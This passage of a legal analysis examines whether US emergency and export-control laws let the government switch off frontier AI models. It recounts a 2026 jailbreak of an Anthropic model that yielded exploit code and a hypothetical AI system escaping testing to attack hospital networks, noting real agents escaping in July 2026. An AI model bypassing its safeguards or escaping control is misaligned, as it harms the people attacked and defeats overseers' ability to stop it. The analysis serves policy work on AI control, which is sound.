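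The government had warned Beetlestone that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", and she replied that Congress had created one. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, called her injunction extraordinary. No appeals court decided whether she and Nichols were right, because Biden (2021), in *Protecting Americans' Sensitive Data From Foreign Adversaries*, revoked the orders against both apps. The rulings remain preliminary decisions by trial judges, which other judges may follow or ignore. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

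### Are weights or answers information?

A developer forbidden to send its weights abroad would argue that a file of numbers is information. IEEPA protects information in any format, and its examples include CD-ROMs, which often hold software. The government would reply that most of the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, while weights control what a computer does and are meaningless to a human reader. LawAI draws the same distinction when it discusses free speech, and it considers it unsettled whether IEEPA's protection covers weights.

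It may also matter whether the developer has published the weights. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies in violation of sanctions. The court held that Congress had exempted mass-produced materials but not materials made to one buyer's specifications. It relied partly on deference to Treasury, so a court today might not follow the ruling. If one did, published weights would have a good claim to the exemption because everyone downloads the same copy, while weights customized for a single foreign buyer would have a poor claim.

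A model's answers are plainly information, but they look custom-made because the model generates each one for a particular user. The government made a similar argument about TikTok, saying that most videos did not exist until someone used the app to make them. Beetlestone was not persuaded, because Congress wanted to protect the wide exchange of information and the app had about 700 million users. A developer with a comparable audience could cite her reasoning. The government would respond that TikTok users were sharing videos with one another, whereas a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person.

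Under Nichols's test, the outcome would depend on why the government acted. If foreign hackers were using a model to break into power stations, officials could say they were targeting the break-ins. If the model was explaining how to make a biological weapon, the information itself would be the danger, and the exemption would be a more serious obstacle. The exemption does not cover exports that certain export-control laws already restrict, including some restricted to stop the spread of weapons. But Congress has since replaced the export law that this exception refers to, so a developer could dispute whether the exception still applies.

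The exemption for personal communications would help a developer less. Nichols read it to cover messages in which nothing of value passes between the people communicating. A subscriber who pays a developer for a model's answers is arguably paying the other party to the conversation, which would put paid accounts outside the exemption. It is less clear whether free accounts would also fall outside it.

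### Cloud customers

IEEPA's most direct use for AI so far involves cloud providers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to disguise their attacks. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the providers to also report foreigners who used their services to train powerful models.

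Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. Providers would have had to set up programs to identify foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any transaction with a foreigner that could produce an advanced model useful for cyberattacks.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order. The rescission withdrew the instruction to require AI training reports but left Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks in place. The rule still appears to be a proposal, so cloud providers do not have to follow it.

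The rule's legal basis was strong, because a foreign customer has an interest in its own account and IEEPA expressly allows demands for records. The same reasoning would support an emergency order requiring a provider to cut off a foreign customer that was training a dangerous model or running a stolen one. Courts would likely uphold that order if officials had evidence of who was behind the account. If officials could see only an American shell company, they would first have to connect it to someone abroad.

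### Testing American models before release

In two sentences, Ball and Frazier dismissed IEEPA as a basis for making American companies submit their models for government review. They thought this would stretch the act and that courts would probably reject it.

The best argument that IEEPA reaches an American company's model starts with foreign sales. LawAI suggested that the president could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, and require foreign developers to follow safety rules before selling in the United States. The statute's text supports this idea. If the president can prohibit a foreign sale, he can prohibit all foreign sales of a model and license only developers that pass. The Supreme Court refused to treat tariffs as a milder form of prohibition, but IEEPA explicitly mentions licenses.

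The leading American developers sell abroad, so in practice they would have to submit their best models for testing. That would make the plan effective but also make judges suspicious. A developer would argue that the president was using its foreign customers as an excuse to create a domestic licensing system that Congress had not passed. Ball and Frazier are probably right about a permanent system, but a condition on foreign sales of one model, imposed for a few weeks during an attack from abroad, would have a much better chance of surviving in court.

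### How the four cases would probably come out

Courts would likely uphold an order barring Americans from buying access to a Chinese company's model if the president based it on the model's role in cyberattacks. The outcome would be uncertain if he cited propaganda or the data users send to China, because those reasons failed in court in 2020. A ban on downloading weights that a Chinese developer had already published would also be uncertain, but more likely to fail, because the foreign interest in the weights is weak and they are available to everyone in the same form.

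Courts would likely uphold an order to stop providing an American model to named foreign hackers or a hostile government's agencies. It is uncertain whether they would uphold an order to cut off every customer abroad. The government could argue that such an order concerns foreign affairs, where most justices would not apply the major questions doctrine, but the order would also stop millions of ordinary people from receiving information. Courts would likely strike down any part of the order that covered American customers with no foreign connection. But a developer that could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones might have to withdraw the model from everyone to comply with the lawful part.

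Courts would likely strike down an order against an American laboratory if its only foreign connection was a minority of its shareholders. If a foreign government controlled the laboratory through its shares, the case would be more like that of bin Laden's trust, and courts would likely uphold a temporary freeze on the weights while officials investigated.

An order to halt a purely domestic training run is the least likely of the four to survive a court challenge, with a chance probably below one in ten. Courts would likely strike it down, however serious the danger, because there is no foreign interest in the property.

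## Can export controls switch off a model?

Export controls are the only emergency tool the government has used to take a frontier model offline. They are easier to invoke than IEEPA because the controlled item can be entirely American-owned. But they cover only exports, and lawyers disagree about whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses a model that stays on American servers.

### The June 2026 order

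On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

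At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer that sued over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

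Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it, and the flaws it found were minor and already known.

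David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm.

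The more detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This weakens the claim that this particular jailbreak gave hackers something new, but it doesn't rule out that a similar technique could have unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. The government has not published the assessment Kessler mentioned.

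Commerce lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organizations, but Fable stayed offline. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned the next day.

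In return, Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane called this "a leash, not a pardon" and pointed out that he had set no criteria for using that right.

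Anthropic negotiated and did not join the one lawsuit that followed. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada who could no longer use the models its product depended on, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned.

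No court ruled on the order, so its withdrawal is no evidence of whether it was lawful. Lutnick may have doubted he would win in court, or he may have got what he wanted.

### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which let companies send most things to most countries without a license.

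Commerce usually imposes a license requirement by adding an item to a published list. The Biden administration added the unpublished weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, but in May, days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. So in June 2026, Commerce had no entry on its list that it could use against Fable or Mythos.

Other rules depend on who will use an item and for what. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a company needs a license to export any item, listed or not, if it knows the item is meant for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Once the bureau informs a company that specific exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching such a user, the company also needs a license for them, whatever it knew before.

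Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. It goes privately to one company and takes effect at once, without public comment. In August 2022 Commerce used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials have used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, with requirements tied to particular foreign buyers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named no buyer and applied worldwide.

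That breadth is hard to reconcile with section 744.22. It covers a hospital in France as well as a Chinese spy agency, and a ban on every foreign user does not look like a control on "specific exports". The government would answer that spies open accounts under false names in friendly countries, so a narrower ban would fail. That is reasonable for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it would be more convincing if officials had explained how military intelligence agencies might use the model.

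Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817, the act's section on emerging technologies. That section helps him because it expressly allows interim controls, including by informing a person that he needs a license. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. He may be right about section 744.22, but section 4817 gives him much less support.

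The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. The act counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled chip design to a visiting colleague from India, she has exported it to India. The rule doesn't cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

### Weights, answers or access

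Export controls apply only if Anthropic has exported something. The government could argue that the export is the model's weights, particular answers the model gives, or the use of a running model.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights. A developer that copied its weights to a server in Singapore would plainly be exporting them. Rozenshtein considers the weights the actual technology, so giving them to a foreign employee in California would be a deemed export. A developer could argue that deemed exports don't include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't read, and that weights are at least as unreadable. But the Commerce Department classed weights as technology in its 2025 rule, and a judge would probably accept that.

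*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might escape the regulations through the exception for published software. That seems unlikely, because the public could use Fable but never received its weights. The exception would be much more useful to a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download.

A control on weights would only have kept Anthropic's foreign staff from working on Fable, without switching the model off. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Such a control could also slow a training run at a laboratory that employs many foreigners, but it would not forbid the run.

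Some answers could also count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gave a user in Iran instructions for making a controlled part for a uranium centrifuge, the developer would arguably have sent technology to Iran. Since 2022 the regulations have also covered technology for developing "intrusion software", which hackers use to break into computers. The regulations exempt information that people share to report and repair software flaws, so much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable might not need a license.

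*Harvard Law Review* notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. If he had restricted only dangerous answers, Anthropic could have filtered them out and kept the models running. To justify a complete ban because of dangerous answers, the government would have to show that the filters did not work, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

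The government's case is weakest for use of a running model, because users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that a foreigner's ability to access a technology does not count as a release unless the technology is actually revealed. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and access to them.

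The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The government could say that if enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model gradually transfers the technology. *Harvard Law Review* answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export. The distillation argument could support an order against accounts that send millions of suspicious questions, but it does little to justify cutting off a Canadian programmer.

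A judge would also ask what else the government's reading would cover. If a foreigner receives an export by using software on an American server, Commerce could send the same letter to almost any American company that sells software online.

The government has a better legal basis for a narrower order, such as one to close accounts linked to Chinese military intelligence. The 2018 act separately lets it control what Americans do to help foreign military intelligence, even if they export nothing, so the order would not depend on whether access is an export. In May 2025 Commerce warned that this authority could cover companies that provide computing power to train AI models for such users.

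### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let Commerce control remote access as well as exports. BillTrack50 summarizes the definition of remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where this poses a serious risk to national security. Supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips they could not buy, but the wording would also fit a model on an American server.

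The bill is not law. It was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* records that Senator David McCormick's version, introduced in December 2025, went to the same committee. Lutnick could not have relied on either bill in June.

Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. A company challenging an order would surely make the same point. The point is fair but not decisive, because a House vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about existing law. Commerce's practice of not applying export controls to cloud services is stronger evidence. If the bill became law, companies in future cases would lose most of their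 argument about the meaning of "export", though they could still dispute how serious the risk was.

### What a company can argue in court

When a company challenges an ordinary agency order under the APA, the agency has to give reasons and show the judge the evidence it relied on. The judge decides for herself what the statute means, and can cancel the order if the agency went beyond it or ignored important evidence. If Anthropic had been able to use the APA, it could have presented its tests of the other eight models and asked why Commerce had restricted only Fable and Mythos.

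In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted officials using powers under the 2018 export control act from the APA's rulemaking requirements and its provisions on judicial review. A company gets a hearing before Commerce fines it, but it would have to break the order first.

The exemption does not mention the Constitution, and judges do not assume that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a fired CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the APA but could argue that it violated his constitutional rights. An AI company could likewise argue that an export order violated its right to free speech or to fair procedure. Under *Dalton v. Specter*, the government would not violate the Constitution merely by misreading the statute.

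To argue that Commerce went beyond the statute, the company would have to bring an ultra vires claim, a claim that officials acted with no legal power at all. FedEx brought one after Commerce said that shipping companies could be liable for carrying illegal exports even if they did not know what was in the packages. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington heard the claim despite the exemption but rejected it. Such a claim requires showing that officials plainly exceeded their powers and violated a clear and specific command in the statute, not just that they probably misread the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared these claims to a "Hail Mary pass" and said they rarely succeed.

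Anthropic could have lost under this standard even if it was right about the law. Its argument that access is not an export is strong, but Congress never specifically forbade Commerce to treat access as one. An ultra vires claim based on the missing comment period might be stronger, because Congress required that period in section 4817. The government could respond by dropping that section and relying on the military-intelligence rule alone.

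A company could also ignore the letter and defend itself if prosecuted. Prosecutors would have to prove that it had willfully exported something without a license, and a judge would decide whether access counts as an export without deferring to the government's view. But the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and hardly any executive would risk that to get a ruling.

Because companies have little hope of winning quickly in court, officials may be able to get them to cooperate without sending another letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary review of new models. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto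 Licensing System* (2026) argued that Congress should guarantee companies access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

### Estimates for three kinds of export order

Courts would likely uphold an export control on model weights. The law's text covers them, at least when a copy leaves the country, and the limits on judicial review would make a challenge even harder. Courts would likely also uphold an order that keeps foreign employees from accessing the weights, but this is less certain because of the argument about object code.

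A court might or might not uphold an export control on a model's dangerous outputs. The control would have the best chance if Commerce named the controlled technology, such as working code for attacking power stations, and didn't restrict the model's other answers. The statute would probably support that order, so the developer's main argument would be a free-speech claim. A letter restricting any answer that might help an adversary would have one of the lowest chances of surviving.

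A ban on all foreign access that forces a company to shut the model off at home, like the June order, has roughly an even chance of surviving a court challenge. Under ordinary APA review, courts would likely strike it down, because access is probably not an export and the June order covered far more people than the danger Lutnick described could justify. The government's chances are better only because an ultra vires claim is so hard to win.

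The government would argue that it never ordered a domestic shutdown, because Lutnick's letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans. The 90-minute deadline weakens that defense because it gave Anthropic no time to sort its users. Officials must have expected the company to cut off everyone, and a judge could treat the order as a disguised domestic ban. Courts would likely strike down an order that openly barred American users, because an American who uses a model in the United States receives no export. A developer that can check nationality quickly could obey another letter like Lutnick's and still serve Americans.

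## Could the president cut an AI system's network or electricity?

If a developer cannot stop its own AI system, officials would have to order the companies that own the cables or power lines to cut off internet or electricity to the machines running it. Congress has passed emergency laws for both industries, but it wrote the cable law for wartime and the electricity laws to keep the grid running.

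### The war powers in the Communications Act

The law on networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It appears in the U.S. Code as 47 U.S.C. 606, under the heading "War powers of President". Lawyers use both numbers.

Subsection (a) applies only while the United States is at war. It lets the president require telephone companies and other carriers to send essential defense messages first. That could help federal agencies communicate during an attack, but it would not stop an AI system. Subsection (b) forbids anyone from obstructing communications by physical force in wartime, and lets the president use the armed forces to prevent it. An AI system that floods a network with junk traffic would not violate that ban, because it uses no physical force.

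Subsection (c) covers radio. The president can use it after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public danger or disaster, or some "other national emergency", or to keep the country neutral in a foreign war. He may then suspend the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) rules for radio stations, close a station and remove its equipment, or let a federal department run it.

Subsection (d) gives the president much the same powers over "any facility or station for wire communication", but only after he proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A pandemic, an earthquake or a purely domestic cyberattack can justify closing a radio station, but not a wire facility. The wire powers end six months after the war or threat ends.

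Congress seems to have chosen the narrower condition deliberately. The 1934 act let the president close only radio stations, and Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. A congressional report on the bill noted that President Wilson had held such a power in the First World War but it was no longer in force. The report also discussed the existing radio power, so the drafters knew its broader wording and did not copy it.

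Under subsection (e), the president decides how much the government owes a company for using or controlling its facilities. An owner who thinks the amount is too low gets 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. The section provides no payment to an owner whose facility the president merely closes, so that owner would have to bring a constitutional claim. The section also protects carriers from liability when they obey a priority order under subsection (a), but not when they obey an order to close something, so a carrier that disconnected a data center could face lawsuits from the data center's other customers. A carrier that willfully disobeyed would face a fine of up to $5,000, and the responsible executives could go to prison for a year.

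### Radio waves from a server

Since the radio power is available in any national emergency, government lawyers would be tempted to apply it to computers. Subsection (c) covers "any device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" across a wide band of frequencies, and every server emits some radiation. LawAI thought this wording could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI, but doubted courts would agree.

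The argument is very weak because the rest of the sentence requires the device to be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added that language in 1951 so that the president could silence signals that might help an enemy navigate. A server's stray emissions would not guide an aircraft from five miles away. The president also could not get the same result by rewriting the FCC's limits on computer emissions, because section 706 bars him from making any amendment that the commission could not lawfully make itself.

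LawAI also wrote that nobody had ever used subsection (c). This appears to be wrong, because the U.S. Code's notes list an order on the use and control of radio stations from December 10, 1941. But nobody has used it against computers. Courts would likely strike down an order that treated a data center as a radio device, but uphold an emergency order to close a cell tower or satellite station that an AI system was using. Most data centers, however, send their traffic through fiber-optic cables.

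### What counts as a facility for wire communication?

The president needs subsection (d) for cables, and the company would dispute what it covers. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994) describes wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition also covers facilities, equipment and services "incidental to such transmission".

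An internet provider's cables and routers easily fit that definition. A provider might still object that a recent ruling took it outside much of the Communications Act. In 2024 the FCC classed broadband companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms, to stop them from slowing or blocking websites. The Sixth Circuit set that rule aside in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). It held that broadband companies offer an "information service", meaning the ability to retrieve, store or process information, and that the act does not let the FCC regulate such a service as a common carrier. The court refused a rehearing in March 2025, and the rule's supporters decided not to seek Supreme Court review, according to Law360's *In re MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*.

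The ruling would help a broadband company resist a priority order, because subsection (a) applies only to a "carrier". It would help much less against a closure order, because subsection (d) applies to any facility for wire communication, whoever owns it, and the court accepted that an information service reaches its users through telecommunications.

The company's better argument comes from the second half of the opinion, on mobile internet service. The judges refused to let the FCC read "the public switched network", a phrase from a 1993 law, to include internet addresses, because in 1993 it meant the telephone system. The company could argue that in 1942 a wire facility likewise meant a telephone or telegraph office. But Congress defined wire communication from the start to cover "signals of all kinds", which makes it hard to exclude a cable that carries signals.

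It is less clear whether a data center is a facility for wire communication. Its routers and cable connections are, but most of the building holds chips that compute. Government lawyers would argue that the chips are useless without the cables, so the whole building is one facility. The owner would answer that the definition covers equipment incidental to sending messages, and that a data center sends messages only to support its computing.

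The Sixth Circuit's reasoning favors the owner. It described an information service as one that manipulates data and a telecommunications service as one that does not, and noted that everyone agreed that companies offering cloud computing and machine learning provide information services. So subsection (d) is best read as covering a data center's connections but not its chips. A cloud service is no easier to reach, since it is software running on those chips.

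If the government tried to use section 706 to control the whole internet, it would also face the major questions doctrine. An earlier Sixth Circuit panel thought even the FCC's broadband rule probably raised a major question, though the judges who decided the case in 2025 did not need to resolve the issue.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

The Supreme Court considered an emergency takeover of telephone and telegraph systems in 1919, under an older law. On July 16, 1918, Congress authorized President Wilson to take over any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the First World War if he considered it necessary for national security. Six days later he took over every telephone and telegraph system in the country. The Postmaster General ran them, mostly through their existing managers, and the companies contracted to give the government their revenue in return for fixed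 payments.

In December 1918, a month after the fighting ended, the Postmaster General announced new telephone rates. South Dakota sued to keep its own lower rates in force. The state argued that the war was effectively over and that raising the price of local calls had nothing to do with winning it.

The state lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). Chief Justice Edward White wrote that Congress had given Wilson the power to take complete control. White called Wilson's motives, and whether he had needed to use the power, "beyond the reach of judicial power". Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without giving reasons.

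*Dakota Central* would help a president who had met section 706's conditions, because under that ruling judges don't review whether closing a line was wise. It offers little guidance on whether an order falls within the statute. Congress had named telephone systems in the 1918 law, and the phone companies were not fighting the takeover. Truman lost the steel case 33 years later because no statute authorized the seizure.

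### One data center, with and without a foreign state

Suppose an AI system running in an Ohio data center is breaking into hospital networks across the country. Its operator rented the servers under a false name, and the data center's owner cannot tell which of thousands of machines to switch off.

In the first version, American intelligence agencies conclude that a foreign military is directing the system. The president proclaims a threat of war and orders every carrier serving the building to disconnect it for three days. Courts would likely uphold the order. The carriers' lines are facilities for wire communication, and a hostile state's attack on American hospitals could reasonably count as a threat of war. Judges would be very reluctant to second-guess the president on that point. The president's own constitutional power to repel attacks would also strengthen the order.

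The president could also order a partial disconnection. A Justice Department opinion on an earlier wording of the radio clause concluded that he could control stations to block particular messages instead of taking them over. By the same reasoning, he could have carriers block only traffic from the attacking servers, if anyone could identify them. That would keep the building's other customers connected and make a free-speech challenge less likely to succeed.

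If the president instead ordered the owner to switch off the chips, it is uncertain whether the order would survive a court challenge, because the chips are probably not part of a wire facility. He would have little reason to take that risk if cutting the lines would contain the system, but it would not if the system had already copied itself to another building.

In the second version, no foreign state is involved. The system escaped while an American company was testing it, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The hospitals are in the same danger, but there is no war or threat of war, so subsection (d) does not apply. The radio power does not cover the fiber lines. Courts would likely strike down a section 706 order to the carriers.

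Government lawyers might argue that the escaped system is itself a threat of war. The statute does not define war, and *Dakota Central* would discourage judges from questioning the president's judgment of the facts. But a court can decide what "war" means without questioning any facts, and an accident at an American company is not a war in any ordinary sense. The president would be much more likely to win if officials did not yet know who was behind the attack and had some evidence that a foreign state was involved.

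A lack of technical means may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal authority. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. In most of those cases, the technical means to stop the system were missing if it was an agent, and a law or institution with the power to act was missing if the harm was informational, economic or societal.

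### The "kill switch" bills

Congress has considered filling the gap in peacetime authority. A bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). Critics called this an internet kill switch. The sponsors removed the power and added a clause saying that the bill did not expand the president's existing authority, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011).

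In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced another bill, S. 3480, which would have let the president order emergency measures to protect critical infrastructure from a catastrophic cyberattack. It drew the same criticism. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee statement *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman replied that the president already had a kill switch, if one was technically possible. Under section 706, he said, the president "could arguably take over or shut down" much of the country's communications during an actual or impending attack. Lieberman presented his bill as a narrower replacement for that broad power. It would have required the least disruptive measure that would work, and congressional approval for any extension beyond 120 days.

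Lieberman's committee approved the bill unanimously, according to *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. But CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, pointed out that the bill left section 706 untouched, so a president would have had both the bill's narrower powers and section 706's blunter ones. In 2011, after Egypt's government cut off the country's internet during mass protests, the three senators tried again with a version that expressly denied the president any power to shut down the internet. Neither bill became law.

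*Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* describes the sponsors' claim that the power already existed as a new and somewhat surprising tack. Lieberman was right about an attack that amounts to a threat of war. He was probably wrong about any other emergency, because he did not account for the difference between the radio and wire clauses.

A company fighting a peacetime disconnection order would have a stronger argument from the text of subsection (d) than from the failed bills. It would cite the bills as proof that Congress had considered this power and withheld it, but bills that died without a final vote are fairly weak evidence. In July 2026 a member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Perez has separately proposed giving officials emergency power to interrupt AI systems through the infrastructure they run on.

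### Asking the carriers

Officials may not need an order if the carriers cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security has a secret procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting down cellular networks in an emergency, mainly to prevent anyone from setting off a bomb by phone. The Benton Institute's *Court won’t force US to divulge secret strategy* quotes a court's description of it as a "unified voluntary process".

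EPIC asked for the document after San Francisco Bay Area officials cut cell service in subway stations in 2011 to disrupt a protest. Homeland Security refused, so EPIC sued under the Freedom of Information Act and won before a trial judge. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in February 2015, as reported in EPIC's *DC Circuit Backs Agency Secrecy on "Internet Kill Switch"* (2015). The judges accepted that publishing the procedure could help bombers get around a shutdown and endanger anyone near an unexploded bomb, according to the Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). Homeland Security later filed a redacted copy, and the trial judge ordered no further disclosure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*.

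*EPIC v. DHS* was only about whether the public could read the government's procedure for shutting networks down. The judges did not decide whether any law authorizes a shutdown or whether a carrier could refuse, though people sometimes cite the case as a ruling that the government may shut networks down.

In the Ohio case, officials could call the carriers and ask for help. A carrier's contracts usually let it disconnect a customer whose equipment is attacking other networks, so it would have legal grounds to help even if the president had no power to compel it. It might hesitate to disconnect a whole building, because most of the tenants would have done nothing wrong.

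### Electricity in a shortage

The older of two emergency powers over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, from 1935. The energy secretary can use it in wartime, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, "or other causes". The secretary may order "temporary connections" and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity would best meet the emergency. The secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing first, so an order can take effect within hours.

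The Trump administration has used this power heavily. In May 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open, and he renewed the order repeatedly. Michigan's attorney general sued, arguing that the long-planned closing of one plant was not an emergency. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, Wright let grid operators in Texas and the mid-Atlantic call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites before resorting to blackouts. Those orders left more grid power for homes and hospitals, but the data centers' computers could keep running.

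During a real shortage, the secretary could probably go further and order a utility to stop supplying a data center so that hospitals kept their power. The order would decide where scarce electricity went, which is the section's purpose. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator disconnect some large new users, including data centers, when supplies run short. Courts would likely uphold a similar federal order, though the data center could object that the Federal Power Act generally leaves states to regulate how a utility serves its own customers.

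An order to cut off a data center because of what it computes is very different, and courts would likely strike it down even if the AI system was doing great harm to hospitals or banks. The actions listed in section 202(c) all supply electricity to someone, and disconnection is not among them. In *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the section is for times when demand exceeds supply, not for times when supply is adequate but officials dislike the fuel. A judge could easily apply that reasoning to an order based on dislike of the customer. The government would point to the phrase "other causes", but it follows a list of shortages, and judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only similar things.

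### When the AI system attacks the grid

The government would have a much better case if the system were attacking the grid itself. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the president declare a "grid security emergency". One ground is a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, the computers and networks that keep the power system reliable. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president finds the emergency continues.

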